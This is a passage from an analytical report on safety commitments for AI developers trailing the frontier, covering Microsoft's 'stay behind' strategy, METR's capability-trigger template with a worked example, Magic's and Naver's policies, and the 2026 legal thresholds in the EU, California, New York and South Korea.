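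His reasons were commercial. The largest models are expensive to build, and reaching a particular result costs less after someone else has done it. Building the best model in the world would also have duplicated OpenAI's work, and waiting let Microsoft concentrate on specific uses. He did not present the delay as a safety measure.

Microsoft could wait because it had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI and used OpenAI's models in Copilot, its AI assistant. Its customers therefore had frontier models even though Microsoft wasn't training any. In the same interview, Suleyman said it was "absolutely mission-critical" for Microsoft to be self-sufficient in AI in the long term, so the arrangement was unlikely to be permanent.

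The lag was also not entirely voluntary. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had included restrictions based on an amount of computation, according to *Microsoft AI chief says company was "set free" from OpenAI* (2026), and a revised deal removed them in late 2025. These restrictions were closer to an enforceable ceiling than Suleyman's public statements were, because OpenAI could hold Microsoft to them. But the two companies could also agree to drop the restrictions once the terms no longer suited them, as they did in the revised deal.

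Microsoft then formed a team to pursue superintelligence. In an interview with Fortune (2025) that November, Suleyman agreed with David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, that "we should accelerate". He added that companies should go as fast as possible, provided they make sure that AI "doesn't harm us". This limit is based on harm and would not keep Microsoft behind other developers.

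Suleyman restated the old strategy in April 2026, the same week he announced its end. On April 2, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027* (2026) quoted him saying "We must deliver the absolute frontier", with a target of 2027. A day later, Albergotti (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't mind following the leader on AI*, quoted him on the "enormous advantage in being just behind the frontier". He was referring to Microsoft's access to preview versions of the best models for its products and its own development work. Albergotti heard "a generous serving of cope" in this and was sure that Suleyman would rather lead. The two statements are compatible if the first describes where Microsoft wanted to be and the second describes where it was.

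By June, Microsoft was openly trying to catch up. Suleyman told Semafor that Microsoft's models were "neck and neck" with the state of the art of a few months earlier and that the company had the resources to close the gap. *Microsoft's AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won't take your job* reproduces another interview from that month, in which he said that pursuing the frontier had been the plan "for the last 18 months". If so, the plan was about four months old when he told CNBC that Microsoft's strategy was to come second.

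In October Microsoft announced that it had finished the main training run of MAI-Base-2. The run took 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia chips, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI's GPT-5.6 using less compute* reports that Suleyman told employees the base model was stronger than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had needed a quarter of the computation. A month later he gave its log-perplexity on OpenAI's test as 0.819, which Faisal describes as close to GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft was no longer trying to stay behind, but it was still slightly behind OpenAI, whose newest models were already below 0.8.

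Microsoft had never made a safety promise, so it did not break one when it changed course. Suleyman had described a way to save money, and the company did something else once it had the freedom and the chips. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term "costly signals" for statements or actions that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backs down. Suleyman's remarks were not costly signals, because Microsoft lost nothing by reversing them and outsiders had no reason to rely on them.

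### What a usable promise has to specify

A real commitment has to be much more exact than "three or six months behind". METR's template for developers behind the frontier contains most of the necessary parts, but it is not a promise to stay there, because a developer that passes its limits may continue under stricter rules.

| Element | Suleyman's description, April 2025 | METR's template |
|---|---|---|
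| Measure | None | Named benchmarks for general ability and for dangerous skills |
| Reference model | "The frontier" | Named models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Margin | Three to six months | Limits "conservatively below" the best scores, with the numbers left blank |
| Date of comparison | Moves with the frontier | Early 2024, as an example |
| Internal models | Not mentioned | Tests during development as well as before release |
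| Exceptions | Not mentioned | None, but the developer can revise the limits |
| Who checks | Nobody | An outside auditor, consulted every three to six months |

The measure should include tests of dangerous skills as well as general ability, and cover whole systems. In July 2026, Microsoft combined a small security model of its own with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which handled the hardest tenth of the tasks. *Optimizing the frontier performance curve* (Suleyman, 2026) reports that this combination came first on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and beat Mythos by 12 percentage points at half the cost. A company that had promised only to keep its own models behind the frontier could have released this system without breaking that promise.

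Scores also depend on testing conditions. One of the biology reference scores in METR's template is 73.1% for OpenAI's o1-preview, based on its most common answer across 32 attempts at each question. A developer that gave its own model one attempt per question and compared the result with that score would make its model look further behind than it is.

Choosing a reference model is difficult because the best model in the world may not be on general release, as with Mythos Preview. If such a model counts towards F, a developer with a three-month lag could publish the weights of an equally capable model three months later. It would be safer to count only models that have been on general release for the whole lag, so that the public has had time to find their problems.

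The date should be equally precise. METR says its example limits are below the state of the art of early 2024, but its reference scores include o1, from a model family OpenAI introduced that September. A developer that took its limits from the wrong column could set its ceiling at a level that models reached more than half a year later.

A margin has to allow for mistakes, since a developer knows a model's exact ability only after training it. METR's template requires the developer to fit scaling laws, which predict performance from the amount of training computation, and use them to forecast when its models will reach each limit. If those forecasts tend to be wrong by two or three months, a three-month lag provides very little protection. A twelve-month lag would allow for these errors and still give defenders a useful amount of time.

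The commitment should cover internal models because thieves can steal them and staff can misuse them. A developer that restricts only its releases could train a frontier model and keep it for itself. It could also catch up with the leaders in a single day by releasing that model.

A promise to stay behind the frontier is most likely to fail through its exceptions. A developer may want an exemption for safety research, or the right to withdraw if its government asks it to catch up. It should write these exceptions down in advance and give long notice before using them. Under METR's template, a committee approves changes at least two weeks before they take effect, but the public learns of them only on the day they take effect. That may be enough notice for replacing an outdated benchmark, but customers and governments would need much longer to prepare for a developer that had decided to race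 to the frontier.

Under the template, the developer publishes its scores with each release and gives the auditor its forecasts. An auditor that relies on what the developer chooses to share could still miss an internal model, so it would also need to see the records of large training runs.

The full commitment fits in one paragraph. A developer could promise that until the end of 2028, no model or system it builds, released or not, will score higher on five named benchmarks than the best model that was generally available twelve months earlier. Its models and systems would also never exceed the scores of one named 2025 model on two further tests, one of virology and one of hacking. An outside auditor would run all seven tests every three months under fixed conditions and publish the results, and the developer would announce any withdrawal from the commitment a year ahead.

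## The case for light tests that trigger a full policy

A developer that promises to stay a year behind the frontier has to stop when it reaches that limit. Many trailing developers would never agree to this, since their business depends on catching up. The third proposal lets them go past the limit if they accept more obligations. The developer runs a few light tests on each model, and once a score passes a trigger, it takes on the duties of a full scaling policy.

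The main advantage of light tests is that a developer doesn't pay for a full policy until around the time its models become dangerous. A basic full policy might cost $2 million a year, which is a waste if the developer's model can't follow a laboratory protocol or find a bug. Running half a dozen public benchmarks, by contrast, takes one engineer a few days. The developer also doesn't need to know how good other companies' models are, because the trigger depends only on its own scores.

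The weak point of this compromise is the trigger. If it comes too late, the developer has a dangerous model and no safeguards, but if it comes too early, nearly every developer needs a full policy and the compromise saves no work.

### The tests in METR's template

METR's template for developers behind the frontier, a draft policy with blanks for the numbers, is the most detailed version of this idea. On its page *Published company policies*, METR describes its sample drafts as illustrative only, not as recommendations. METR also warns in the template that the full measures in its second half may be inadequate for companies building the most advanced models.

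Under METR's template, a developer can treat its model as safe to build and release, at least as far as catastrophes are concerned, if the model meets three conditions:

1. It scores below a "general capability threshold", a set of limits on ordinary benchmarks.
2. It scores below every "pre-hazard threshold", a set of limits on tests related to dangerous skills.
3. It has had no special training on chemical or biological data, beyond what a typical language model gets.

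To test general ability, METR suggests MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects), SimpleQA (short factual questions), MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (short programming exercises). The developer sets limits slightly below the best scores of early 2024.

The pre-hazard tests cover three dangers. For biological weapons, METR suggests ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench, which test whether a model understands laboratory protocols and can find errors in them. For hacking, it suggests eyeballvul, in which a model looks for known security flaws in real software, and for automated AI research, LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. The developer should set the score limits for these tests well below the scores of both human experts and the leading models of early 2024, because METR regards simple benchmarks as only a rough proxy for dangerous abilities.

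The third condition, which applies to models like Evo 2, has no test. Such models are immediately subject to the full measures, but METR notes that biological design tools may need safeguards that the template doesn't cover. A developer such as the Arc Institute would learn little from the template except that it can't use the light regime.

A model has to stay under every limit, so adding a test can only make the rule stricter. Extra tests are useful because models are often much better at some tasks than others. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model built for reasoning, scored 7.6% on SimpleQA, against 39.0% for GPT-4o. A developer that tested only for factual knowledge would fail to flag a model that had weak factual recall but was very good at mathematics.

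### Two models from an invented developer

Suppose a company called Tern adopts the template. It fills in the blanks using METR's reference scores, and over the next year it builds two models:

| Test | Reference scores in the template | Tern's limit | Tern 1 | Tern 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | GPT-4o 85.7% | 80% | 72% | 79% |
| SimpleQA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9% | 25% | 9% | 12% |
| MATH | GPT-4o 76.6% | 70% | 55% | **84%** |
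| HumanEval | GPT-4o 91.0% | 85% | 74% | 83% |
| ProtocolQA | Human experts 79%, GPT-4o 57.4% | 45% | 36% | 42% |
| BioLP-Bench | Human experts 38.4%, GPT-4o 20% | 15% | 8% | 12% |
| eyeballvul | Claude 3 Opus 14.1% | 10% | 4% | 7% |
| LiveCodeBench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% | 40% | 24% | **46%** |

Tern 1 is below all eight limits and has had no special biological training. Tern can release it and publish the scores.

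Before training Tern 2, the company uses scaling laws to forecast how much computation reaching each limit would take. Suppose it also trained two smaller versions of Tern 1, with a hundredth and a tenth of the computation, and they scored 6% and 12.5% on LiveCodeBench. The company converts each score s into odds, s/(1 − s), which gives 0.064 and 0.143 for the small models and 0.316 for Tern 1. Each tenfold increase in computation multiplied the odds by about 2.2. The 40% limit corresponds to odds of 0.667, or 2.1 times those of Tern 1, so a model should reach it with nearly nine times as much computation as Tern 1.

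Tern 2 uses only five times as much. The formula predicts a score of 36%, and the company expects to stay in the light regime.

But Tern 2 scores 46%, because the company also trained it, unlike the earlier models, to reason at length before answering. It exceeds the limit on MATH for the same reason. Its other six scores are still low, including all three that bear on biology and hacking, but exceeding one limit would have been enough to trigger the full measures, which take effect immediately.

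Forecasts like this are also hard to make for very small models. If a developer's small models are all guessing on a four-way multiple-choice test, they all score about 25%, and there is no trend to extrapolate. *IronLLM* (2026), which describes a family of models with about 0.6 billion parameters for robots and similar devices, found most existing benchmarks too hard for models of that size. It added fill-in-the-blank versions of the tests to track progress early in training.

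### Tern's new duties

Tern notifies its chief executive, its outside auditor and its staff, and starts what METR calls the capability evaluation process. Tern has to find tasks that a model with the dangerous ability could certainly do, and show that Tern 2 can't do them. Testers must try as hard as a criminal who had stolen the weights, for example by fine-tuning the model to attempt harmful tasks or by having several copies work together. For biological weapons, METR also suggests having people without technical training do harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills, some with the model's help and some without. A committee at Tern and an outside organisation then decide which abilities the results rule out.

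If Tern can't rule out that its model would help with chemical or biological weapons, it needs security that keeps out most criminal gangs and dishonest insiders. Before releasing the model, it also needs safeguards that deny malicious users any meaningful help. If the model can automate AI research, Tern has much heavier duties, including protection against the top-priority operations of national intelligence services. Few trailing developers could meet that requirement.

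The duties for hacking are vague. The developer studies whether its model could do catastrophic damage out of proportion to its value for defence and, if so, should "consider" security requirements, safeguards or restricting the model to verified users. After Kimi K3, hacking seems likely to be the first dangerous ability that trailing developers reach, so this part of the template most needs tightening.

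Tern repeats the process for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last model it evaluated this way. It also does so at least every six months, because new tools and prompting methods can make an old model more capable.

The template has three rules for halting:

- Tern may not train its models further than an approved safety case allows. The safety case has to show that the next round of training won't take the model past a dangerous threshold without the matching safeguards, and both Tern's committee and the outside organisation must approve it.
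- Tern may not deploy a model until it has confirmed that its security matches the model's abilities.
- If it can't confirm this within four weeks of starting the evaluation, it must halt further frontier development until it can.

If Tern starts on March 1, it has until March 29. G42 allowed itself six months for the first phase of its policy alone. A company that only began preparing on the day of the trigger would very likely have to halt for months if its model needed stronger security. A company therefore has to start preparing while its scores are still low, which is the purpose of the forecasts. Tern's forecast was wrong by ten percentage points, and this mistake could delay it by half a year.

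### Has any developer met its trigger?

Magic and Naver both wrote simpler triggers into their own policies.

Magic's AGI Readiness Policy relies mainly on a public coding test. If a Magic model scores more than 50% on LiveCodeBench, the company must introduce a full set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities. If the evaluations aren't ready by then, it must halt development until they are. The threshold is just above the 48.8% that METR lists for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so when Magic adopted it, a model that passed would have roughly matched the best models on the market.

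Magic has probably met this trigger or is about to. On September 8, 2026, the company announced in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that its newest base model predicts unseen text better than any openly available base model. The post doesn't include a LiveCodeBench score, but after brief extra training in mathematics, the model passed 90% on the 2026 AIME, a competition for strong school students.

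Other models with similar AIME results score far above 50% on LiveCodeBench. Microsoft AI (2026) reports 94.5% on the AIME and 87.7% on LiveCodeBench for its MAI-Thinking-1. *Gemma 4*, Google DeepMind's results page for its open-weight models, lists 89.2% and 80.0% for the largest model. Even a much smaller Gemma model, which scored only 42.5% on the AIME, reached 52.0% on LiveCodeBench.

Magic's model may have scored below 50% on LiveCodeBench in September, because Magic had given it extra training only in mathematics and base models do badly on that benchmark. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) lists five base models with scores between 18.1% and 30.8%. But Magic's next step is to train the model to work as a coding agent, and a company that wants to build the best coding model in the world probably wouldn't stay below 50% for long.

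Magic's policy would then require it to run its full evaluations before developing the model much further. In September, Magic had not released the model and planned to publish an updated policy covering conditions for deployment and safety requirements during training. It may have run the evaluations privately, but outsiders can't tell because Magic didn't publish the score for its trigger, which anyone could have understood.

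Naver's rule is based mainly on elapsed time. In its *AI Safety Framework*, Naver (2024) divides AI into "hyperscale", "frontier" and "future" systems. It aims to assess frontier systems for loss-of-control risk every three months, or sooner if their performance increases sixfold. Hyperscale systems have no assessment schedule, and Naver will decide about future systems when they exist.

It is unclear which of these categories Naver's own model belonged to. Two months after the framework came out, a Naver blog post (2024) called HyperCLOVA X, the company's main model, both a "frontier AI model" and the world's third "hyper-scale" one. Naver should have tested it every three months if it was a frontier model, but did not have to test it at all if it was a hyper-scale one.

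If HyperCLOVA X was a frontier model, its first assessment was due by September 2024. About eight would have been due before July 2026, when, according to Edaily, Naver replaced the framework with one that also considers how people use a model. Naver did not promise in the 2024 framework to publish the results, so the framework gives outsiders no way to check whether these assessments took place.

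The sixfold rule is even harder to apply. A model that already scores 20% on a benchmark can't improve sixfold, because its score would have to reach 120%. Naver suggests using training computation as an indicator, but this leaves out gains from better algorithms. Magic's September model needed about 15% less computation than its July model, so it would not have counted as growth under Naver's rule. But Magic had made its training 24 times more efficient in those two months, so effective compute had grown about twentyfold.

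METR's rule would have triggered a new evaluation here, since it requires one after a fourfold increase and this increase was twentyfold. The six-month timer alone would not have triggered one.

### How a trigger can fail

A model can jump past a trigger between two tests. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* lists a LiveCodeBench score of 18.1% for the base version of one Gemma 4 model, which has about 25 billion parameters. Google DeepMind reports 77.1% for the finished version. The two teams tested under different conditions, and the finished model could reason at length before answering, but people will also use it that way. A developer that tested its model only at the end of the first stage of training would think it was far below Magic's 50% trigger, but the later stages might carry it far past that level in weeks.

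Watching training more closely is only a partial remedy. Magic compared two versions of its latest model, one trained with ten times as much computation as the other. The larger version's prediction error on worked mathematics problems was only 9% lower, but after further training in mathematics, it solved 72% of a private set of hard problems, while the smaller version solved 31%. A developer that tracked only prediction error would have had little warning of that gap. Developers also need to complete a small-scale version of the later training and test the resulting model.

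Test questions can also leak into training data. Magic built its private test because it found that some other companies' models had already been trained on AIME problems. *From Abstract to Contextual* (2026) reports results on competition problems rewritten as practical scenarios. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, solved 90.9% of 500 problems from MATH in their original form, but only 78.8% of the rewritten ones. It may have memorised some of the originals, or it may have had trouble extracting the mathematics from a story.

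Leakage of test questions into training data is a fairly harmless error for a trigger. It makes a model look more capable than it is, so the full measures take effect too early and the developer wastes some money on tests.

Saturation is also less of a problem for a trigger than for a promise to stay behind the frontier. GPT-4o scored 91.0% on HumanEval in 2024, so the test can hardly distinguish between today's best models, but it can still show that a weak model has passed 85%. Saturation becomes a problem if the developer wants to raise that limit, because the test has little room above it.

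The obvious response is to switch to a harder test, and then the choice of test can decide the outcome. In June 2026 the AI company Cognition introduced a coding benchmark with three levels of difficulty. *Introducing FrontierCode* compares Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at the time, with Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight one:

| Level | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi's score as a share of Claude's |
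|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond (hardest) | 13.4% | 3.8% | 28% |
| Main | 34.3% | 16% | 47% |
| Extended | 51.8% | 37% | 71% |

If Moonshot had set its trigger at half the leading score, Kimi K2.6 would have exceeded it on the Extended level but not on the other two. A developer can therefore stay under light rules by choosing the hardest test. To prevent this, developers should name their tests before they train a model and, when they replace a test, run the old and new ones together for at least one release.

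The hardest failure to fix is that general scores can miss specialised skills. Magic gives priority to software engineering and AI research and deliberately neglects subjects such as local news and facts about famous people, with very uneven results. It estimates that its training method matches DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese base model, with 21 times less computation on mathematics papers and 120 times less on computer science papers. A general-knowledge quiz would underrate such a model at the work that METR worries about. METR's pre-hazard tests address this for three dangers, but none of the suggested tests would detect a trailing developer's specialisation in something else, such as persuasion.

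### Which models still qualify

If a developer copied METR's early-2024 levels today, very few useful models would qualify for the light regime. These are the published scores of some small or openly available models on tests close to those in the template:

| Model | Test | Score | Template's reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | LiveCodeBench | 80.0% | 48.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | LiveCodeBench | 52.0% | 48.8% |
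| Gemma 4 E2B | LiveCodeBench | 44.0% | 48.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B (previous generation) | LiveCodeBench | 29.1% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 500 problems from MATH | 90.9% | 76.6% |
| Soofi S (base model) | Minerva-500, competition mathematics | 79.4% | 76.6% |

The comparison is rough because LiveCodeBench adds new problems over time, and METR's reference score comes from problems published in April and May 2024. But most of the gaps are too large for this to matter much.

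The most striking case is Gemma 4 E2B, which takes up 2.58 gigabytes and runs on an iPhone. Google's *Gemma 4* developer page also lists its speed on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer the size of a credit card. The model scores slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but METR wants the limit well below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, and under Tern's limit of 40% Gemma 4 E2B would trigger the full measures.

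Soofi S is a German model from July 2026, built to give the country its own open model. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that it scores below a Qwen model of similar size at competition mathematics, and it is not a frontier model. Yet it passed GPT-4o's level before any of the later training that usually raises such scores.

The gap is still growing. On December 4, 2026, the Chinese company ModelBest released MiniCPM5-15B, which can also run on a phone. IT之家's *面壁智能开源 MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B* (2026) reports that it scored 32 points on the problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Models of IronLLM's size probably still qualify for light treatment, along with older models and some unfinished ones.

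General benchmarks no longer track the dangers they were supposed to indicate. METR chose the levels of early 2024 as a baseline because the models of that time seemed safe enough. Small models have since become very good at mathematics and programming puzzles, but those skills alone aren't enough to make a weapon, so high scores don't show that a model on a Raspberry Pi could cause a catastrophe.

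A developer that fills in the blanks now should therefore treat the two sets of limits differently. It can raise most of the general limits if someone has thoroughly tested models at the new level and found that they lack the dangerous abilities. But it can't raise them very far, because some of the leading developers' 2025 models may already have reached the biological threshold.

The biology limits should stay where they are because METR ties them partly to human expert scores, 79% on ProtocolQA and 38.4% on BioLP-Bench, which don't become outdated when a new model comes out. The template gives no human reference score for the hacking and programming tests, and a developer would do well to add one.

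### Arguing from a reference model

Raising a limit in this way relies on a reference model, and the same reasoning can spare a developer the full evaluation after a trigger. METR's template allows this reasoning in a single sentence, G42 uses it to screen its models, and the European Union has a similar rule for models that are as safe as an existing one.

Let R be the reference model, N the new model and D a dangerous ability, such as guiding a beginner through making a pathogen. The argument has three premises:

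1. R can't do D, even when testers try hard to bring the ability out.
2. N scores no higher than R on a chosen set of tests, under the same conditions.
3. A model that is no better than R on these tests is also no better than R at D.

If all three are true, N can't do D either.

The argument is strongest within one family of models. For example, Gemma 4 E4B and Gemma 4 31B belong to the same generation from the same developer, and E4B scores lower on all six benchmarks for which Google DeepMind lists both models' scores. If thorough tests had shown that the 31B model can't help with a pathogen, the developer could reasonably skip most of those tests for E4B. A developer comparing its model with another company's has a weaker case, because it usually doesn't know what data the other model was trained on. For that reason, METR's sample policy for frontier developers accepts only a reference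 model that the developer knows well.

The first premise is false if R could do the tasks but refused. Several of the biology scores in METR's template come from versions of OpenAI's models with their safeguards in place, and a model that refuses some questions will score lower than it could. If Tern uses such a score to set a limit, the error only makes the limit stricter, but it could be disastrous if Tern treats the score as proof that the reference model is harmless, because anyone can strip the refusals from an open-weight model. Someone also has to retest R from time to time, because a model that failed at a task in 2024 might succeed with the tools of 2026.

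Leaked test questions undermine the second premise. If R was trained on the answers and N was not, N will look weaker than R even if the two are equally capable. Leakage is therefore much more serious here than for a simple trigger, where it only makes the developer too cautious.

The third premise fails for specialised models. N could match R on MMLU and MATH but have been trained on ten times as many virology papers. Some of the tests therefore have to be close to D, and the developer should check whether N's training data differ from R's in a way that matters.

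Errors can also build up over a series of comparisons. Suppose a developer accepts any model that scores within two points of its reference model, then uses each new model as the reference for the next. After ten releases, its model could be 20 points better than the only one that anybody tested. The developer should always compare new models with the one it has test results for.

Many small companies only fine-tune models that others have trained. If such a company adapts Kimi K3.1 Pro to draft contracts, its model will fail the light tests the first time they are run. The company can easily compare its model with the original, but this can't show that its model is harmless, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is itself good at hacking. At most, the comparison can show that the new model is no more dangerous than the original, which anyone can already download.

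## The case for product safety and legal duties alone

A company that adapts Kimi K3.1 Pro to draft contracts is far more likely to hurt someone with a bad contract than with a cyberattack. Under the fourth proposal, the company should therefore focus on making its product safe, obey the laws that apply to it, and promise nothing further about catastrophes.

### Ordinary harms

Most of the harm from AI products is mundane. A health chatbot recommends the wrong dose, a hiring tool rejects women, or a coding assistant writes insecure code. A developer behind the frontier can cause all of these harms, perhaps more easily than OpenAI can, since weaker models tend to make more mistakes. It also has a good chance of preventing them because it knows its customers and can watch what goes wrong, whereas it probably knows very little about pathogens.

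Money spent on preventing catastrophes can't be spent on these problems. Suppose a small developer runs a health assistant, and $2 million a year of extra checks by doctors would prevent five deaths a year. The same sum would pay for a basic version of a full scaling policy. If the worst attack its model could assist would kill a million people, the policy saves more lives only if it lowers the yearly chance of such an attack by more than 1 in 200,000. If the model can't follow a laboratory protocol, the policy achieves practically nothing and the doctors are a much better investment. But a reduction of that size would not be hard to achieve if the model is close to a biological threshold.

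The developer therefore has to know that its model is weak. Cost is a good argument against a $2 million programme, but hardly an argument against a few days of light tests.

Legislators have also deliberately exempted smaller companies from duties to plan for catastrophes. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, to avoid over-burdening start-ups. The threshold then rose to $500 million, according to a later analysis by the committee. In Europe, independent experts led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for the most advanced models. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's web edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*. On this view, a trailing developer that adopts a full policy takes on duties that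 elected governments chose not to impose on it.

### Naver's move from models to services

Naver has the most developed policy of this kind. On July 7, 2026, it replaced its 2024 framework with *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (Naver, 2026), under which it manages the safety of services instead of individual models.

The company gives some good reasons for the change. In 2024, its AI services typically sent every request to one large language model. Many services now combine several models, some of them from other companies. The same model can also need different safeguards in a shopping tool and a medical one. Song Dae-seop, who leads Naver's AI safety policy, made a similar point at the launch, as Lee (2026) reports in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework*. A policy that covers only a developer's own models would miss a lot in these cases. For example, Microsoft's record score on CyberGym came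 from combining its own small model with one of OpenAI's.

Naver first considers who a service could hurt: its users, other members of society, or the "AI service ecosystem". It then considers what they could lose: their life or physical safety, something of economic value, or fair treatment. This gives nine categories of risk. An impact matrix determines how much Naver does about them:

| Service | Risk level | Naver's response |
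|---|---|---|
| Sensitive field, high impact | High | Impact assessment before launch, safety evaluations afterwards |
| Sensitive field, low impact | Notable | Safety measures designed for the service before launch |
| General field, broad use | Notable | Safety measures designed for the service before launch |
| General field, narrow use, low impact | Low | Safety measures for the service, then improvements after launch |

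The sensitive fields are those in which AI can count as "high-impact" under South Korea's AI Basic Act. Only the top row requires a formal impact assessment before launch.

The Naver teams that build and run the services carry out the framework. A risk management working group and the AI Safety Center, which Naver set up in March 2026, guide and check them. The board's risk management committee makes the final decisions. This is a serious structure, and it covers the governance measures that small developers can most easily copy.

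However, the new framework drops the quarterly tests for loss of control. METR's comparison of company policies lists two dangers that the 2024 version covered, loss of control and misuse such as making biochemical weapons. Naver says it built its new risk categories on the 2024 misuse risks, but it no longer mentions loss of control or weapons. The company is now introducing agents that act on users' behalf, such as a shopping agent, so it dropped the tests just as they were becoming more relevant. Naver could reply that outsiders had no way of checking the old tests anyway. It says only that it will examine new risks as the uses of AI change.

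The matrix also can't be used to identify a dangerous model inside a harmless service. If Naver put a model with expert knowledge of viruses into a narrow shopping tool, the tool would probably be placed in the bottom row. Naver has also published the weights of some smaller HyperCLOVA X models. The matrix does not fit these models because anyone can download and adapt them, so they have no single field or scope of use.

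### Cohere's version

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, has focused on everyday harms from the start. The risks in its framework, such as illegal discrimination and insecure code, are plausible problems for a bank or hospital that buys a Cohere model.

Naver and Cohere both leave out thresholds for catastrophic abilities, but they organise their work differently. Naver starts from the service because it runs its own search engine and shops. Cohere sells models that other companies build into their services, so it has less control over how people use those models.

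Cohere has signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, including the chapter on catastrophic risks, so it has agreed to follow much stricter rules if one of its models passes the legal threshold. The company works on product safety until the law requires something else, which is probably the most consistent form of the fourth proposal.

### Where the law draws the line

The main laws use training computation to decide which models need catastrophic-risk measures. They count the total number of arithmetic operations in training, so 10^26 operations is ten times as much as 10^25. This was the position in December 2026:

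| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^23 operations, for a general-purpose model | Documentation and a copyright policy |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Also risk assessment, safeguards, security and incident reports |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in revenue | Also a published safety framework that the company must follow |
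| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | More than 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in revenue | A published safety framework and incident reports |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 operations, with further conditions | Risk assessment and mitigation, and a system for handling incidents |
| US federal law | None | None |

The EU sets the strictest threshold, at 10^25 operations of training compute. CSET (2025) lists GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above it, and both are now far behind the frontier. Developers below the threshold must still document details such as the model's architecture, training data and energy use. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers must keep these records for ten years and respond within 14 days to requests from companies that build on the model. Free, open-source models are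 exempt from the documentation unless they pose a systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale dangers from the most advanced models.

Other parts of the AI Act depend on what a system does, so they apply to models of any size. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and, from December 2026, apps that make non-consensual sexual images. It classes some other uses as high-risk, such as sorting job applications or scoring people's credit. Legislators have postponed the high-risk rules until December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. But Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) notes that they left the duties for general-purpose models in place.

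The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million. Developers with older models have until August 2027 to comply.

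A company can show that it complies with the law by following the voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, most of them behind the frontier. They include Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Cohere, but no Chinese company. xAI signed only the safety chapter. CSET expected signatories to gain a presumption of compliance. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, notes that only official harmonised standards can give that presumption, and that the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose AI models.

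California's full rules apply only to companies that meet both a computation threshold and a revenue threshold. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the revenue test includes affiliates, so a rich parent company can't avoid it by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary. A developer that meets only the computation threshold has lighter duties. It must publish a report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*.

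Large developers must publish a framework and follow it. They must also send the state government summaries of any catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns (Plural Policy, *SB 53*, 2025). They face fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature's analysis. A company below the computation threshold has no duties under the law, whatever its revenue.

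New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar, but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on January 22, 2026. Its rules on high-impact uses and on labelling AI-generated content will affect most Korean developers long before they train a model with 10^26 operations.

Congress has not passed a federal equivalent. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of light regulation, as Woodhouse, Birnbaum and Lowenkron report in *Trump signs order seeking to limit state-level AI regulation via lawsuits*. A developer that relies on the law to define its duties therefore has to accept that they may change for political reasons.

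### Who the White House accord covers

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 29, 2026, is the nearest thing to a national standard, but it is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it concerns companies that train and deploy frontier models and adds no new regulatory requirements. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, agreeing to four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

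On December 3, the White House announced deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the six companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls should be in place by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have the board committee meet by then.

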